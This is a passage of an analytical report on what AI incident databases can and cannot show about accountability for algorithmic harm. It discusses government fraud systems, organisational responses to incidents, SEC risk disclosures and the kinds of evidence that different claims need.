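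The legal evidence is stronger but easy to misuse. A list of cancelled systems leaves out challenges to systems that stayed in use, so eight successes in ten challenges doesn't show that lawsuits usually succeed. The AIAAIC repository includes cases with other outcomes. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) says that the Public Law Project, a British legal charity, challenged a Home Office algorithm that flags suspected sham marriages, and that the case was still unresolved in the latest reports. The eight successes do show that courts and other authorities found legal faults that an earlier check might have caught.

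The direct evidence is weakest for registers, because the study doesn't compare governments with and without them. The difficulty of compiling the list is a good argument for registers, since it shows that outsiders can't find out what their governments use. The best evidence on whether publication also changes what agencies do may come from another industry. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research on US mining companies, which had fewer injuries once they had to report their safety records to investors. A mine's injury record is much more informative than the name and purpose of an algorithm, so a register that also listed errors and complaints would be more likely to have a similar effect.

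Prior assessment has a different weakness, in that it can't prevent harm if officials are free to ignore it in private. In 2014, before robodebt began, another department warned its planners, who went ahead anyway. Even publishing an assessment may not be enough. Xiao and colleagues describe a New York City law that requires employers to publish audits of AI hiring tools but not to fix the problems found. The robodebt case therefore supports a stronger rule than the study proposes, under which an agency could not launch a system until it had publicly answered the objections.

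Redden and colleagues say agencies should stop using systems that automatically accuse people and leave them to prove their innocence. The study makes this proposal in its discussion but doesn't list it separately among its final ten. It is probably their best-supported proposal. Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS both worked this way, and in both cases the people affected often had less access to the relevant records than the agency did.

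### Who answers for harm

*From Incidents to Insights*, by Richards, Benn and Zilka, uses AIID's records to argue that an organisation often faces no more pressure when everyone knows that its system caused the harm. News reports rarely give engineers enough detail to learn from, so the paper studies what people did after an incident instead. It mentions one exception, a fatal self-driving car crash for which a researcher used official investigators' published findings to help identify 24 sources of risk.

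The paper examined the 48 incidents that had at least one report tagged as a response. The same known organisation had developed and deployed the system in about 45 per cent of all incidents, but in only 33 per cent of those with responses. Neither the developer nor the deployer was known in 9.4 per cent of all incidents and 29 per cent of those with responses. These shares imply that roughly 15 per cent of incidents with no known developer or deployer had a tagged response, compared with 4 per cent of those where one known organisation did both.

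The comparison is weaker than it looks because the tag covers very different things. AIID meant it for official statements by developers and deployers, but 97 per cent of the tagged reports did not meet that definition. When the culprit was unknown, editors tagged the reactions of victims, campaigners and legislators. For example, after fake nude images were made of students at a New Jersey high school, parents organised, police investigated and politicians called for new laws, although nobody had yet publicly identified the maker or answered for the harm.

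The paper's individual comparisons are more persuasive. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay sent racist messages to the public, but opened an official investigation within a month when one of its systems harmed an organisation. The paper treats this as tentative evidence that organisations get better responses than individual users. Two incidents involving one company can't establish a general pattern, especially since they happened years apart and caused different kinds of harm.

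The paper also identifies a group of government cases, in which an agency uses another organisation's system on the public. These make up 37 per cent of the incidents where the developer and deployer are known and different, and a third of them involve police. Seven concern ShotSpotter, which uses microphones to locate gunfire. The paper warns that a small team of editors submitted many of the police reports. In one response it describes, Detroit police added safeguards to facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit, but continued to defend the technology. The city and its supplier were easy to identify from the start, but the lawsuit seems to have prompted the safeguards.

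Xiao and colleagues measured responses across a larger collection, the 1,060 complete incidents AIAAIC had received before December 2024. They developed ten categories of action from 200 cases with substantial follow-up, then used GPT-4 Turbo to look for those actions in the whole collection, allowing several per incident.

| Action | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 541 | 51% |
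| Investigation | 357 | 34% |
| Legal action begun | 176 | 17% |
| Content removed or product recalled | 121 | 11% |
| Fine, criminal charge, dismissal or similar | 114 | 11% |
| Change to the system's design | 112 | 11% |
| Public outcry | 95 | 9% |
| Change in law or policy | 79 | 7% |
| Compensation | 65 | 6% |
| Product or feature discontinued | 47 | 4% |

They group the actions by purpose and report that 54 per cent of incidents involved acknowledgement, 47 per cent an attempt to establish responsibility, 15 per cent a remedy and 28 per cent reform. The reform figure is generous because it must include some removals and recalls, and deleting one harmful image, for example, is hardly reform. The other three kinds of reform add up to only 238 cases, or 22 per cent, even if none overlap.

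The basic finding, that statements are far more common than compensation, is probably sound. But a public statement appears in the first news story, while compensation may come years later, when reporters have lost interest. Australia was still agreeing new payments to robodebt's victims in 2025, a decade after the scheme began. An incident from 2024 had little time to lead to a settlement before the data ended, so the 6 per cent figure is probably too low. The model matched human coders on 87 per cent of its decisions about actions, but the test used only 20 incidents for each kind of action, too few for a reliable error rate on the rare kinds.

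The study's categories also fit public-sector failures badly. It divides those responsible for harm into AI companies and end users, and groups all government bodies with regulators. In one of its cases, Sweden's privacy authority fined the national police for using Clearview AI's facial recognition without proper authorisation. Because the police and the privacy authority fall in the same group, the count can't show how often governments compensate people they have harmed. A compiler repeating the study for public services should separate the agency at fault from the one that enforces the rules.

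### What companies tell investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must tell investors about important risks, and they can be liable for misleading statements. Allmendinger and colleagues used these disclosures to test whether companies had warned of the kinds of harm their AI later caused. They sorted incidents and passages from company filings into the same 24 types of risk, then compared each incident with the filings in force when it began and with what the company disclosed next.

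| | Disclosed afterwards | Not disclosed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosed before the incident** | 845 | 7 |
| **Not disclosed before** | 99 | 950 |

In half of the 1,901 incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk beforehand and did not do so in its next filing. When Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die in November 2024, its parent company Alphabet had already warned investors about that type of risk. When changes to Google's search algorithm cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent that month, Alphabet had not disclosed the matching risk in earlier filings and did not do so in the next one.

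The two cases illustrate the main pattern. Filings covered 67 per cent of incidents in which a system failed, made errors or came under attack, but only 2 per cent of those that damaged public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power. To test whether this was only because companies disclose more kinds of technical risk, the researchers shuffled the risk types 1,000 times among each company's incidents from the same year. By chance alone, companies would have disclosed 29 per cent of the social harms in advance, but they actually disclosed 1 per cent.

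The companies may not have broken the law. They have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and harm to Turkish newspapers may cost Alphabet very little. Allmendinger and colleagues make this point and conclude that filings record risks to companies rather than to the people affected. They suggest either requiring companies to report harm to others or having public authorities impose fines large enough for investors to care about.

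The figure of one half is also out of date, because the share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. But much of the new disclosure is vague, since almost half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI. Only 23 incidents led a company to add details of the product or harm to its filings. Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76 per cent of the incidents, so the study is mostly about how those five write their filings.

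Governments don't file reports with the SEC, and 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents involved no company that does. But the method would suit public services well. A compiler could compare the risks that an agency listed in a register or impact assessment before launching a system with the harms that people later reported. If agencies regularly predicted privacy problems but not false accusations, the comparison would show which questions to add to the assessment form.

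### Arguments in favour of automation

Nearly all published uses of these databases argue for more caution or disclosure, and no prominent defence of automation appears to rest on them. This is to be expected, because the lists leave out systems that work. The OECD comes closest to a middle position. It wants organisations to document incidents in ways that "do not hinder AI's positive outcomes", and an opponent of regulation could cite its remark about the falling share of AI news. Redden and colleagues also say they don't want to discourage innovation, and that stopping a system is not always a bad outcome.

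Defenders of automation could also misuse the lists. They could divide AIID's 362 incidents in 2025 by the hundreds of millions of people who used AI that year and conclude that harm is extremely rare, but this would follow only if AIID contained most harmful events, which its own editor denies. Or they could cite the 30 government systems that officials stopped before full use as evidence that existing checks work, but this ignores harmful systems that nobody has stopped. Critics make the same mistakes when they treat a rising count as proof of rising danger, or a list of cancellations as proof that most systems fail.

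The best statistical argument for any automated system here is the falling crash rate of self-driving cars, which combines reports that companies must send to regulators with the distance driven. To defend its fraud model in the same way, an agency would have to publish how many people it assessed with the model and how many of them it wrongly accused.

### What kind of claim each one is

Much of the confusion comes from treating claims of different kinds as if they needed the same proof.

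| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence it needs | Can the lists supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence: this has happened | A government has used an unlawful fraud system | One well-documented case | Yes |
| Mechanism: this is how it happens | A secret model prevents officials from checking its scores | Documents or testimony from inside a case | Sometimes, with further research |
| Frequency: this is how common it is | Many government systems do not work | A random sample, or a full count with a denominator | No |
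| Trend: this is becoming more or less common | AI is becoming more harmful | Comparable rates for two periods | No, unless reporting and exposure are known |
| Cause: this makes the difference | Registers prevent failures | A comparison with similar places or systems that lack them | Rarely |

The same slogan can belong in several rows. "Being identifiable does not mean being held accountable" is an existence claim if it means that some well-known companies have escaped consequences, and AIID has plenty of examples. If it means that identifying a company makes no difference, it is a causal claim, which 48 incidents with inconsistent tags can't support. "Companies under-disclose risk" is a frequency claim, and it is unusually well supported for one group of incidents because the researchers had a complete set of filings to check. It would become a causal claim if someone argued that fuller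 disclosure would have prevented the harm.

Governments can sometimes make policy without the harder kinds of evidence. A legislature can ban automatic accusations of fraud after seeing what happened in Michigan and Australia, without knowing how many other agencies make them. An expensive requirement for every agency, such as a full assessment of each minor tool, is harder to justify from individual cases. Its value depends on how many serious failures it would prevent, and to estimate that number a government would need to test some of the systems that no database lists.
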